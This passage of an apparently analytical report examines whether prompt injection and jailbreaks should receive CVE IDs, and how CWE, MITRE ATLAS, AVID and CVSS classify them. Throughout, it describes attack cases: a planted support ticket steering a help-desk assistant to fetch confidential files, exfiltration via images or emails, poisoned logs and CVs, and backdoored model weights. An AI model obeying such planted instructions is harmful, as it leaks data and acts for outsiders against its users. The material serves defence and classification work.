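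Testing models for this flaw is also difficult in practice. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examines servers that connect models to tools and rejects the usual test, a successful attack on a selected model, because the result depends on the model and the attacker's wording. It looks instead for a route by which an outsider's text can reach the model, together with some conditions on meaning. This test places the flaw in the software, and the result does not change when the deployer switches models. Almost every useful agent has such a route, so the test would flag nearly all of them without the conditions on meaning.

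### Deliberately poisoned weights

NVIDIA makes one exception for deliberately backdoored models, which it accepts may deserve a CVE ID because the poisoned weights are a discrete thing that people can track. An attacker can create a backdoor by slipping malicious examples into a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. An image classifier, for instance, might mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where data and weights came from is often the better answer.

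Under the CVE rules, CVE Numbering Authorities may treat a product that somebody has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, but they must not treat general-purpose malicious code as one. A reputable developer's model could therefore get a CVE ID after somebody tampered with it, while a model that a criminal built as a trap probably could not.

Suppose an attacker had poisoned the help desk's model so that a certain phrase in a ticket made it request confidential files. The tool would still need a path check, which would have prevented the leak. But the company would also have to replace the model, because the same phrase might cause a leak through another tool.

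The exception also weakens the general rule a little. Poisoned weights suit a vulnerability database because users can identify the bad file and replace it with a good one. The attacker's intent is irrelevant to this. If a developer accidentally released an update that followed instructions in planted text far more often than the previous version did, users could identify the bad version and go back to the old one. By NVIDIA's own test of usefulness, it would be reasonable to give that update an ID.

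### Why databases are different

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A shop's website might take whatever a visitor types into the search box and paste it into a query. If the visitor types part of a query instead of a product name, the database may run it. In blind SQL injection, the attacker works out the stolen data one bit at a time from the website's responses rather than seeing it directly.

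NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If an application gives an attacker raw access to database queries, the database still works as designed, and the flaw is in the application. NVIDIA argues that a model likewise performs inference as designed, while the application fails to control access or detect malicious queries.

The weakness of this comparison is that databases offer a reliable way to prevent the attack. With a parameterised query, the program fixes the query's structure first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. An application author who pastes text into a query has neglected an available safeguard. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that parameterised queries solved SQL injection, rather than any improvement in recognising malicious queries. They work because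 SQL, unlike the ordinary language of a prompt, has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same objection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and at that level there is no difference between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but they are imposing a distinction that the technology does not have. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

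David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges for him. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and limit the damage.

This is a good reply to NVIDIA's analogy, but it doesn't follow that the model's developers should be the ones to act. If models have nothing like a parameterised query, it is unfair to accuse application developers of failing to use one, and it is natural to say that the model falls short. Yet David C addresses most of his advice to people who build systems around models. He says they should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do, and constrain those tools with ordinary code. If a system can't tolerate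 the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model.

He also recommends a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the help desk, an assistant reading an outsider's ticket could then open only the files that the outsider was allowed to see. The planted instructions might still confuse the model, but it would have nothing confidential to send.

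Researchers have tried to give models a counterpart to the parameterised query. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes *StruQ* as putting instructions and data in separate channels and relying on a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. This requires retraining and a different interface, so a company that rents a closed model can't easily add it. If the approach became reliable, a model developer that did not offer it would be much easier to blame.

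### Is there a secure way to use a language model?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical version of David C's claim. They consider models that convert trusted instructions and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. Suppose an ideal observer sees one representation and has to guess which source it came from, when both are equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

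½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources' representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0.98, the observer will be wrong 1% of the time. The error rate can be zero only if there is no overlap, and words such as "write" appear in both instructions and documents with the same initial representation. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding words have altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

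They also note that there are unlimited ways to encode the same message and that developers can train a model on only some of them. From both points, they conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that it will make the same decision, such as whether to call a tool, regardless of how an outsider encodes their text.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often a model will fail. It is consistent with a model that fails once in a billion attempts and with one that fails every day. The property that Pant and colleagues study is also narrower than safety, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however an attacker encoded it, would have that property.

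The theorem does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call goes ahead. It therefore does not rule out that an unreliable model could be part of a secure product, which is the possibility that matters most for the CVE rules.

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, which is possible because ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. Containing that problem took about three decades of layered defences. The precedent supports NVIDIA's position, since CNAs assign IDs to the programs that overflow their memory and not to the design of the computer. But a programmer can prevent an overflow by checking the length of the data. Whether an application developer has an equally good defence against prompt injection depends on what the application is for.

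For narrow tasks, the answer seems to be yes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the simplest of their six patterns, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. The help desk could use this pattern to let the model send one of twenty approved guides or pass the ticket to an employee, so the worst a planted instruction could do is make it send the wrong guide.

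A more flexible pattern has the agent decide which tools to call before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient. The entry can still change what the email says, so the pattern protects the choice of actions better than their content.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) divide the work between two models. One reads the untrusted text but can't act. It passes only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the second model, which can act but never receives the text itself. In their shopping agent, each customer review becomes two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. An instruction hidden in a review can't get through this conversion. The success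 rate of attacks fell to zero in all three case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs. But these were partial agents that concentrated on the difficult parts, and a dishonest review could still give a bad product a high score. Jacob and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem.

These designs work by removing abilities from the agent, and some products need those abilities. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. *Twin Agent* (2026) similarly warns that secure designs can make an agent much less useful and are not practical for every task. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantees hold only relative to a policy somebody has specified beforehand. A rule such as "read only the manuals folder"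 is easy to write, but a complete policy for an assistant that handles all of somebody's email would be much harder.

Controls outside the model can also perform badly. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two, Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL, with five models, using 200 attack-task combinations for each pairing of control and model. In nine of the ten pairings, the range of plausible success rates for attackers overlapped with the range for an undefended agent. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. Because the test simplified CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, its poor result is weak evidence about the full system.

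NVIDIA's position is therefore strongest for products with a limited job. There is a secure way to build a help desk that sends out approved guides, and a supplier who ignores it has made an ordinary security mistake. But nobody has yet demonstrated a way to secure an assistant that reads anything and may do almost anything without turning it into a recognisably different product. A CNA would have to consider what the product is meant to do, because that affects whether a language model can be used securely in it.

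### Delivery route or vulnerability?

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, reaches much the same position as NVIDIA on more practical grounds. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he estimates that in about 95% of cases, prompt injection only delivers the attack, and the vulnerability is whatever the software lets the model do next. He concedes that prompt injection is sometimes a vulnerability itself.

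Thacker imagines an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker's message could lead it to leak the summary by displaying an image from the attacker's website, sending an email, or requesting a web page. The developer could load images only from trusted sites, require approval for outgoing email, and let the assistant visit only addresses the user has supplied. Each fix would leave the other two leaks open, so these are three vulnerabilities under the CVE Program's test of independent fixability. He complains that companies nevertheless reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection.

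The 95% figure is a guess from experience and depends on what people build. Thacker's exception is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alarms. If an attacker can write something in the logs that makes the model miss a real threat, there is no tool call to block. A person could check every log entry, but that would leave little reason to have the AI analyst.

Jacob and colleagues' method would not help much here either. Even if the model that reads the logs could pass on only "threat" or "no threat", the attacker would still win by changing that answer. The same problem arises in David C's example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. In both cases, the product exists to judge text that an interested party wrote, and the wrong judgement is itself the harm.

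Thacker accepts that prompt injection should probably count as a vulnerability in its own right in such cases. He recommends better prompts, filters and training, then accepting the remaining risk. The model's role is hard to ignore here because the software isn't missing any obvious control. But somebody chose to let the model decide unsupervised, so a CNA might reasonably name the log analyst as the affected product.

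Daniel Miessler, a friend of Thacker's who also works in security, disagrees with him in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He compares an application that uses a language model to the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers makes the Pope vulnerable, even though the Church accepts the risk. Similarly, he argues, an application that lets a model read untrusted text is still vulnerable, even if the company has good reasons to accept the risk.

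Miessler also appeals to consistency. Everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and it too results from mixing commands with data, so he thinks prompt injection deserves the same name. But security specialists attribute SQL injection flaws to the application, not the database, so Thacker could accept the parallel in full and still say that the bug is in the software around the model. Miessler himself notes that prompt injection is worse because ordinary language has no parameterised queries. That difference makes the model look more defective, but it also makes the SQL precedent less relevant.

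He also fears that if developers regard the confusion of instructions and data as just how models work, they will stop looking for alternatives, such as signed instructions or separation in hardware. This is a fair worry about NVIDIA's position. If every CVE record names an application, application developers will feel most of the pressure to improve, although only model developers can change how models read text.

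Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "vulnerability". Thacker means a bug that a company can fix after somebody reports it, while Miessler means anything that adds to a system's risk. Prompt injection plainly qualifies in Miessler's sense. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP still ranks it as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. But OWASP can rank a risk without deciding which product is defective, whereas a CNA can't publish a record without naming one. The two men are closer on what a report should contain, since Miessler agrees that bounty hunters should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

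### Should researchers report every successful injection?

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, objects to reporting individual injections privately and waiting for a fix. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that blocking one planted text does little for users, because researchers will find another that works, often on the same day, and that calling the problem "fixed" gives people false confidence. He regards an agent's exposure as a design choice that trades off power against risk, and thinks the public should see what the supplier has chosen.

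Bargury would treat injections like malware. When researchers find a new malicious program, they publish a fingerprint of the file so that others can detect it, rather than reporting the program to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

The comparison fits people who install a harmful program better than it fits the help desk, where the employee only asked the assistant to handle a ticket. If opening an ordinary document let a stranger run commands on a computer, Microsoft would certainly treat that as a vulnerability in the program that opened it. Microsoft could then correct the faulty code, but a developer who blocks one ticket's wording has made no such correction, so Bargury is right that the block should not count as a repair.

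He does want researchers to report mistakes in an agent's architecture. For the help desk, that would mean reporting the missing path check or the overly broad permissions and treating the ticket as a demonstration. Thacker similarly advises bounty hunters to name the unauthorised action in a report's title instead of writing "prompt injection".

### When does a jailbreak break a security policy?

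All these arguments assume that the model's mistake lets somebody do something the deployer has forbidden, but many jailbreaks do not. A user who gets a chatbot to insult him has broken the developer's content policy, but he has not obtained anyone's data or disabled anything.

A rough way to tell a security policy from a content policy is to ask whether the answer would be acceptable if someone else had requested it. A customer may see her own records but a stranger may not, so a chatbot that gives them to the stranger breaks a security policy. A developer that prohibits instructions for making a weapon normally prohibits them for everyone, so a chatbot that provides them breaks a content policy, even though the consequences could be far worse than those of most data leaks.

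The same input can break both kinds, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its training and issue him a refund. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar distinction in the rules for a safety bug bounty it launched in March. Getting rude language from a model is out of scope, and OpenAI asks researchers who gain access to data or features beyond their permissions to report this to its separate security programme.

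The distinction becomes less clear when developers give different customers different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If a developer reserves the less restricted version for approved customers, a refusal by the public version becomes a rule about who may do what. A jailbreak would then give a member of the public an ability meant only for those customers. One could call this an increase in access, which the CVE rules list as a security impact, though a CNA might reply that the attacker has only obtained text.

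The advice to fix the surrounding software also works badly for content jailbreaks, where the danger is in the model's answer. *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps* (Bargury, 2024) calls jailbreaks expected behaviour and urges companies to build applications that can withstand them. It mentions a public event at the DEF CON security conference where participants reportedly collected more than 17,000 jailbreaking conversations, without any significant effect on how quickly people found new ones. Bargury's advice works well when the danger lies in what the model can reach, but restricting a model's tools won't stop it from explaining how to make a weapon. Protection against that has to come from the model's training or from a filter on its inputs and outputs.

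The jailbreaks that depend most on the model therefore often have the weakest claim to a CVE ID. They may still need confidential handling. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* points out that publishing a powerful jailbreak could help people obtain dangerous information before the developer responds, and argues that researchers outside the closed bounty programmes have no safe way to report one. Bargury's case for openness is much less convincing for such jailbreaks.

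### Does a vulnerability have to be fixable?

In April 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a programme to reward people who reported security flaws in its products. The rules, as quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a further, verifiable security impact. The stated reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

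This is a sensible reason to keep jailbreaks out of a programme that pays for each flaw. The company has to know whether two reports describe the same flaw and when that flaw has been fixed. Two jailbreaks with different wording might exploit one gap in a model's training or two, and often nobody can tell. But OpenAI was explaining how its programme worked, and people who cite the sentence to show that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities are reading too much into it.

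The CVE rules recommend assigning an ID to a flaw whether or not a fix is available, even if the product is discontinued and will never receive another update. A user who can't get a fix may still want to know about the danger so they can disconnect or replace the product.

Some flaws can't be fixed even in principle. One example in the rules is CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Attackers can create two different files with the same fingerprint. Fixing this would mean turning MD5 into a different algorithm, so people had to stop relying on it where such forgeries mattered. Because the flaw is in the algorithm itself rather than in one application, it is a precedent against the view that a component working as designed can't have a CVE ID.

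But MD5's users could switch to stronger algorithms. If an ID covered all language models, users would have no safer model to switch to, and NVIDIA would be right that the ID gave them little to act on. An ID for one unusually susceptible model would be more useful, as long as the alternatives were clearly better.

It would also be strange to make fixability part of the definition, because a jailbreak could then become a vulnerability on the day somebody discovered a remedy, even though the model and the attack had stayed the same. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares current safety training with past mistakes in cybersecurity and calls for developers to design models for security from the beginning. If somebody succeeds, jailbreaks that now look unavoidable will turn out to have had a remedy.

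The word "discrete" in OpenAI's explanation raises a harder problem than "fixed". If a CNA can't tell whether two jailbreaks are independently fixable, the CVE rules recommend a single ID, and the same doubt would apply to later jailbreaks. All of them could end up in one permanent record saying that people can bypass the model's safeguards, which users already know. A CNA could also avoid the problem by treating the safeguards as an inherently imperfect defence, whose bypass does not normally count as a vulnerability. Either argument is better than pointing to the lack of a fix.

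In July 2026, OpenAI turned an earlier biology bounty into an ongoing private programme for universal jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). A submission must defeat a biosafety challenge that the company defined in advance, so the company can decide whether a report succeeds without first knowing whether or how it can repair the model.

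## What do CWE, MITRE ATLAS and AVID record about such an exploit?

A CVE record describes a vulnerability in a named product, so whoever writes it has to decide which product is vulnerable. Three other public catalogues record different things: CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of flaw, MITRE ATLAS lists the methods attackers use against AI systems, and AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) collects evidence of AI failures, including accidental ones. An analyst could file the help-desk leak in all three but would have to describe it differently in each.

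### How CWE would classify the help-desk leak

MITRE maintains CWE, and CVE records usually cite at least one CWE entry to identify the kind of mistake that caused the vulnerability. According to CWE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. Each entry describes a mistake in "the product" without specifying whose, so an analyst can file each part of the leak separately.

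| Part of the leak | Nearest CWE entry |
|---|---|
| The tool opened a file outside its folder | CWE-22, path traversal |
| The tool's account could read too many files | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges |
| The framework asked nobody to confirm the request | CWE-356, missing user interaction for a potentially unsafe action |
| The model treated a ticket as instructions | CWE-1427, improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting |

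Only CWE-1427 is specific to language models. General software weaknesses also make up 13 of the 17 entries in CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection that MITRE published in April 2026. These 13, which include path traversal and unnecessary privileges, often turn up in AI products. The other four are CWE-1427, failure to validate a model's output (CWE-1426), badly chosen model settings (CWE-1434), and failure to handle altered images or sounds that fool a recognition system (CWE-1039).

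Some flaws in AI agents involve no prompting weakness. CVE Find's *CWE-78 Detalhe*, a copy of a CWE entry, includes a flaw in an AI agent platform (CVE-2024-6091), where an incomplete list of forbidden inputs let attackers run operating-system commands. Every weakness cited for this flaw could occur in a program without a model.

### What CWE-1427 covers

CWE's entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model confuse users' input with the developer's instructions. Neutralizing input means making it harmless before passing it on, as a website does when it converts a visitor's text so that browsers won't run it as code. By this definition, the weakness is in how the application builds the prompt, and the model's confusion is the result.

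The entry's longer explanation attributes more of the problem to the model. It describes language models as designed to treat all instructions as legitimate, often with no way to recognise malicious ones. If that is right, application developers can't solve the problem just by writing better prompts. CWE also lists several stages at which the weakness can arise, including the application's design, the model's training and the integration of the two. Someone who sees CWE-1427 in a record therefore learns roughly what happened, but not which supplier should fix it.

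In July 2024, CWE version 4.15 added prompt injection as an example under CWE-77, command injection, in which outside input alters a command that one component sends to another. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had submitted a separate entry for prompt injection the month before. CWE's AI working group commented on it, and the final text also used parts of two proposals from 2023. CWE introduced the entry as CWE-1427 in version 4.16, later in 2024, and classified it as a more specific form of command injection. MITRE still lists the entry as "Incomplete".

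CWE narrows the entry in its advice to analysts, warning that the root cause might be a different weakness if the main problem is a jailbreak or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted. It doesn't name the other weakness. This makes the help desk case hard to classify, because an outsider wrote the ticket, but the help desk has to read outsiders' tickets to be useful.

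Citing two entries is one way to deal with the doubt. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, cited both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 for CVE-2026-123653, a flaw in the open-source agent DeepSeek-Reasonix. CWE-349 covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

An analyst could also focus on what the software did with the model's reply. CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, covers products that use a generative model and don't properly check its output against a security, content or privacy policy. The framework that passed on the file request fits this description well. But MITRE discourages analysts from citing the entry, because people often misinterpret it and it may change. It recommends CWE-94 (code injection) when software directly runs code that a model wrote, and CWE-77 for most prompt injections. MITRE wrote that advice before CWE-1427 existed and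 has not updated it since.

Before version 5.0 revised its research notes, the CWE-1426 entry compared many real prompt injections to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and a later query runs it. On this view, the model is just another route by which hostile input reaches software that doesn't guard against it. Joseph Thacker takes a similar position.

The two examples in CWE-1427 need very different fixes. In one, an application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries. Entry numbers have a fixed format, so the developer can reject any other input and prevent an attacker from inserting an instruction. In the other, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its hidden prompt, and the developer adds an instruction never to reveal it. According to CWE, the risk is much lower after this change, but nobody can confirm the problem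 is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring.

The help desk is more like the joke agent, because customers must be able to write tickets in ordinary language. CWE rates cleaning user input as highly effective against this weakness. That rating is plausible for entry numbers but much too high for support tickets.

### Two records with the same label

The records for CVE-2026-126767 and CVE-2026-78379 both cite CWE-1427 and no other weakness, but they describe very different problems.

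In CVE-2026-126767, a logged-in user of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, could get the product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the ID, filed it under CWE-1427, listed REMS up to version 1.0.0 as affected and did not name any model. In CVE-2026-78379, also filed under CWE-1427, a tool in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools could run an attacker's code without the human approval it was supposed to require. Amazon assigned that ID and told users to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

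The label fits REMS reasonably well, since the model gave a user something the developer had told it to withhold. It also directs whoever fixes the flaw to the prompt, which is the right place to look. But the safest fix is probably to remove anything confidential from the prompt, because a model may not reliably obey an instruction to keep a secret. CWE advises that a different entry might be needed if the main concern is that sensitive information got into a prompt by mistake. If the hidden instructions contained nothing sensitive, the remaining harm is that they could help someone write further injections, which is the reason VulnCheck gives.

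For Amazon's tool, the CWE-1427 label is more likely to mislead. The record's title describes the flaw as a consent bypass caused by how one tool passed arguments to another. This sounds like an ordinary coding mistake that let some requests skip an approval step meant for all of them. A developer who saw only the CWE-1427 label might rewrite the prompt or switch to a more resistant model, and requests could still skip the approval step. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, would have directed the developer to the right code.

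Amazon's choice has some basis, because an attacker would reach the tool through a prompt, but a CWE entry is meant to identify the mistake rather than how an attacker exploits it. VulnCheck made a similar choice for MoviePilot (CVE-2026-77931), describing a command injection vulnerability but citing only CWE-1427. In April 2026, the CWE program acknowledged that common attacks on AI were still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

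### Linking the model's weakness to the tool's

CWE has two ways to describe weaknesses that occur together. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for another. CWE's *Chains and Composites* uses the same example as the CVE rules, an integer overflow that leads to a buffer overflow. In a composite, several weaknesses create a vulnerability only when all of them are present, so removing any one prevents it.

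A chain describes the order of events in the help-desk leak better than a composite does, because the model's mistake sent a forbidden request to a tool that didn't check it. The fit is imperfect, since the model did not cause the check to be missing. The leak resembles a composite in that either a more resistant model or a path check would have stopped it, but it is not a true composite because either weakness can do damage without the other.

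Cross-site request forgery, which CWE lists as a composite, is a closer precedent. A malicious website gets a visitor's browser to send a request to a second site where the visitor is logged in, and the second site carries it out. The component weaknesses include failing to verify where a request came from and acting as an unintended intermediary. At the help desk, the model was the intermediary, and the tool could not detect that the request came from an outsider. Website authors usually prevent these forgeries by checking that a request came from their own pages, although browser makers have added protections too.

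CWE can therefore describe a flaw that involves two suppliers' products. But its list of chains and composites, which MITRE last updated on 27 October 2026, includes neither CWE-1426 nor CWE-1427. The closest example is CVE-2024-3402, cited in the CWE-1426 entry, in which a chatbot interface failed to clean the model's output and so let an attacker's code run in users' browsers.

According to CWE, two code scanners can correctly report different links of the same chain. Similarly, a tool author who cites path traversal and a researcher who cites CWE-1427 could both be right about the help desk.

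Two broader entries match arguments that suppliers might make. CWE-435 covers improper interaction between components that each behave correctly, so a model developer and a tool author could both cite it to argue that their products worked as designed. It is too abstract to identify what needs repair. CWE-1357 covers reliance on an insufficiently trustworthy component, which would instead put the application at fault for depending on the model.

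Version 5.0 of CWE gave MITRE better ways to represent such cases. MITRE can now mark entries as overlapping, explain the relationship between two entries, and list AI-specific stages, such as training, at which a flaw may arise. New fields called "dimensions" identify what an entry is mainly about, such as a behaviour or a resource. So far MITRE has made little use of these features for prompt injection. In CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, version 5.0 changed only the examples, and the entry still links to only one other weakness, command injection.

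### ATLAS describes the attack

MITRE ATLAS describes what the attacker does, so it doesn't require anyone to decide which component is defective. A tactic is a goal the attacker has at one stage, such as getting stolen data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies list the techniques used in a real attack or a realistic exercise, in sequence.

An ATLAS case study could describe the whole help-desk leak, from the planted ticket to the outgoing reply, without calling the model, the framework or the tool defective.

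ATLAS can still help a defender decide where to act. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2026) used it to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The Center mapped attack patterns to ATLAS, drew them as a flow and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. In the help-desk example, the call to the file tool is a chokepoint because the attacker needs it however the ticket is worded. But this only shows where a defence would be efficient, not who is at fault, since a tool author might add a check there to contain somebody else's mistake.

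ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- "feasible", if it has worked in research
- "demonstrated", if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system
- "realized", if an attacker has used it in a real incident

The grade applies to the technique, not to a product, so a real attack on one company's assistant could make a technique "realized" without showing that any other company's assistant is exposed.

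The catalogue began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists the current release as 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, with 16 tactics. EC-Council, a security training organisation, counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. In October 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 33 case studies and 26 mitigations. It has therefore grown quickly, even if EC-Council's 170 includes sub-techniques. Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE's center, attributes some of the new material to the center's Secure AI project and to collaboration with industry.

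In September 2024, MITRE announced the first version of its AI Incident Sharing website, where organisations can report incidents (MITRE CTID, 2024). For combined exploits, these reports could be more informative than CVE records, because the attacked organisation knows which model it used, which tools it connected and what permissions it gave them.

### AVID also covers failures without an attacker

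AVID has a broader scope than ATLAS. It covers unintentional failures as well as attacks, and classifies potential harms under security, ethics and performance. If the assistant wrote ruder replies to customers with foreign names, or regularly misquoted the refund policy, AVID could record that. Neither failure would normally qualify for a CVE ID.

AVID has two kinds of record. A vulnerability record describes a general way in which AI fails, and a report documents one example of it. AVID divides reports into four types, in increasing order of quantitative evidence:

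- an issue, based on one or a handful of samples
- an advisory, based on several incidents
- a measurement, with data and a metric
- a detection, which is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical

AVID would class a single help-desk leak as an issue. If researchers submitted a thousand test tickets and counted how often the model followed planted text, the result would be a measurement. Measurements suit language models better than yes-or-no records do. AVID could record the success rates from Gray Swan's competition as measurements before anyone agreed on how high a rate counts as a defect. Detections would bring back that disagreement, because somebody has to choose the threshold.

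AVID started with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. Its maintainers have since rebuilt the database around general-purpose AI and agents. Early contributors found its long submission form a nuisance, so AVID added software to import results from vulnerability scanners and audit tools.

AVID is still active and has listed new reports in 2026, but its current release has no new vulnerability records. AVID says that the definition of an "AI vulnerability" is still evolving and that it is using a working definition while it concentrates on reports. It could therefore record the help-desk leak now as evidence, without settling what general vulnerability the leak represents.

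### How the choice of vulnerable system changes the score

The choice of product also affects how urgent a flaw looks. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System), which the incident-response association FIRST maintains, rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the vulnerable system is the one that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are any others that the flaw harms. For each group, the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately.

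The same leaked file would produce different ratings depending on which part of the help desk the scorer treated as vulnerable:

| Vulnerable system | Loss of confidentiality there | Loss of confidentiality elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The file tool, together with the files it controls | High | None |
| The language model | None | High |
| The whole assistant, including its files | High | None |

If a record lists the model as the vulnerable system, the harm is only to a subsequent system, the one holding the company's files, because the model itself lost no secrets. CVSS 4.0 gives less weight to such harm, so the score would be lower than if the record listed the tool, even though the customers would have lost just as much privacy.

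The older CVSS version 3.1, which many records still include, uses one set of harm ratings and a separate field for whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. For example, suppose a remote attack needs no login or help from a user and causes a serious loss of confidentiality but no other harm. It scores 7.5 if the harm stays within the vulnerable component and 8.6 if it spreads. Blaming the model could therefore raise the score under version 3.1 but lower it under version 4.0.

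For CVE-2026-78379, Amazon rated all three kinds of harm to the vulnerable system as high and harm to other systems as none, which produced a critical score of 9.2 under version 4.0. An attacker's code would have run on the machine hosting the agent, so Amazon evidently counted that machine as part of the vulnerable system. VulnCheck gave the REMS flaw a score of 5.3, for a low loss of confidentiality.

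The boundary is harder to draw for Context7 (CVE-2026-75130), also filed under CWE-1427, because the flaw is in Context7 but the harm falls largely on the computers of people whose coding agents connect to it. Context7 supplies documentation to these agents, and instructions planted in that documentation could lead an agent to leak passwords or delete files on its user's machine.

Scorers could make the choice less arbitrary by treating everything a customer installs together as one system. This would work for a product that arrives complete, but it wouldn't settle the help-desk case, because the company assembled its assistant from several suppliers' components, and other customers of the same file tool may have connected it to something else.

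### What none of them records

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is a guide for developers, not a register of individual flaws. The help-desk leak would fall under several of its headings, including "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a product more power than it needs. CWE lists that phrase as another name for CWE-250. Tenable (2025) describes a separate OWASP list of risks for agents, including hijacked goals and misused tools.

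None of these catalogues has a standard way to record the combination of model version, tool version and permissions that made an exploit work. Amazon's record lists the affected versions of its tools but no models, so a customer who can't upgrade immediately can't tell from it whether switching models would reduce the danger. AVID could hold a measurement of a model's susceptibility, but that number might change once a deployer connected the model to different tools.

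The catalogues also don't record what each supplier had promised about its component, although whether the tool or the model is at fault may depend on those promises. A CNA can explain this in the CVE record, but someone who searches by CWE number will find only the label the CNA chose, not the reasons.

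## Where do published vulnerability records put the defect?

Researchers studying large sets of vulnerability records have mostly found ordinary programming mistakes in the software around the model. They had to do much of the sorting by hand because the records have no standard field for whether an exploit needs a model. Their work is good evidence about what goes wrong in AI software, but much weaker evidence about how often models are at fault, because the rules for writing CVE records favour naming software.

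### GitHub advisories that mention language models

Shifat and colleagues studied whether ordinary security advisories capture the risks that a language model adds. They searched GitHub's database of flaws in open-source packages for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. These affected 133 packages, which the researchers sorted by what would be left of each without its language-model features.

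| Relation to language models | Packages | Advisories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package would lose its main purpose | 84 | 226 | LangChain |
| It works without a model, but people often use it alongside one | 16 | 34 | n8n, a workflow tool |
| It has little or no connection | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs |

About one in eight of the advisories that the keyword search found therefore had little to do with language models.

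None of the ten most common weaknesses in the 295 advisories was specific to language models. Code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialization appeared 22 times each. Operating-system command injection, which has a separate CWE entry, appeared 19 times, as did cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Path traversal, the help-desk tool's weakness, appeared 18 times.

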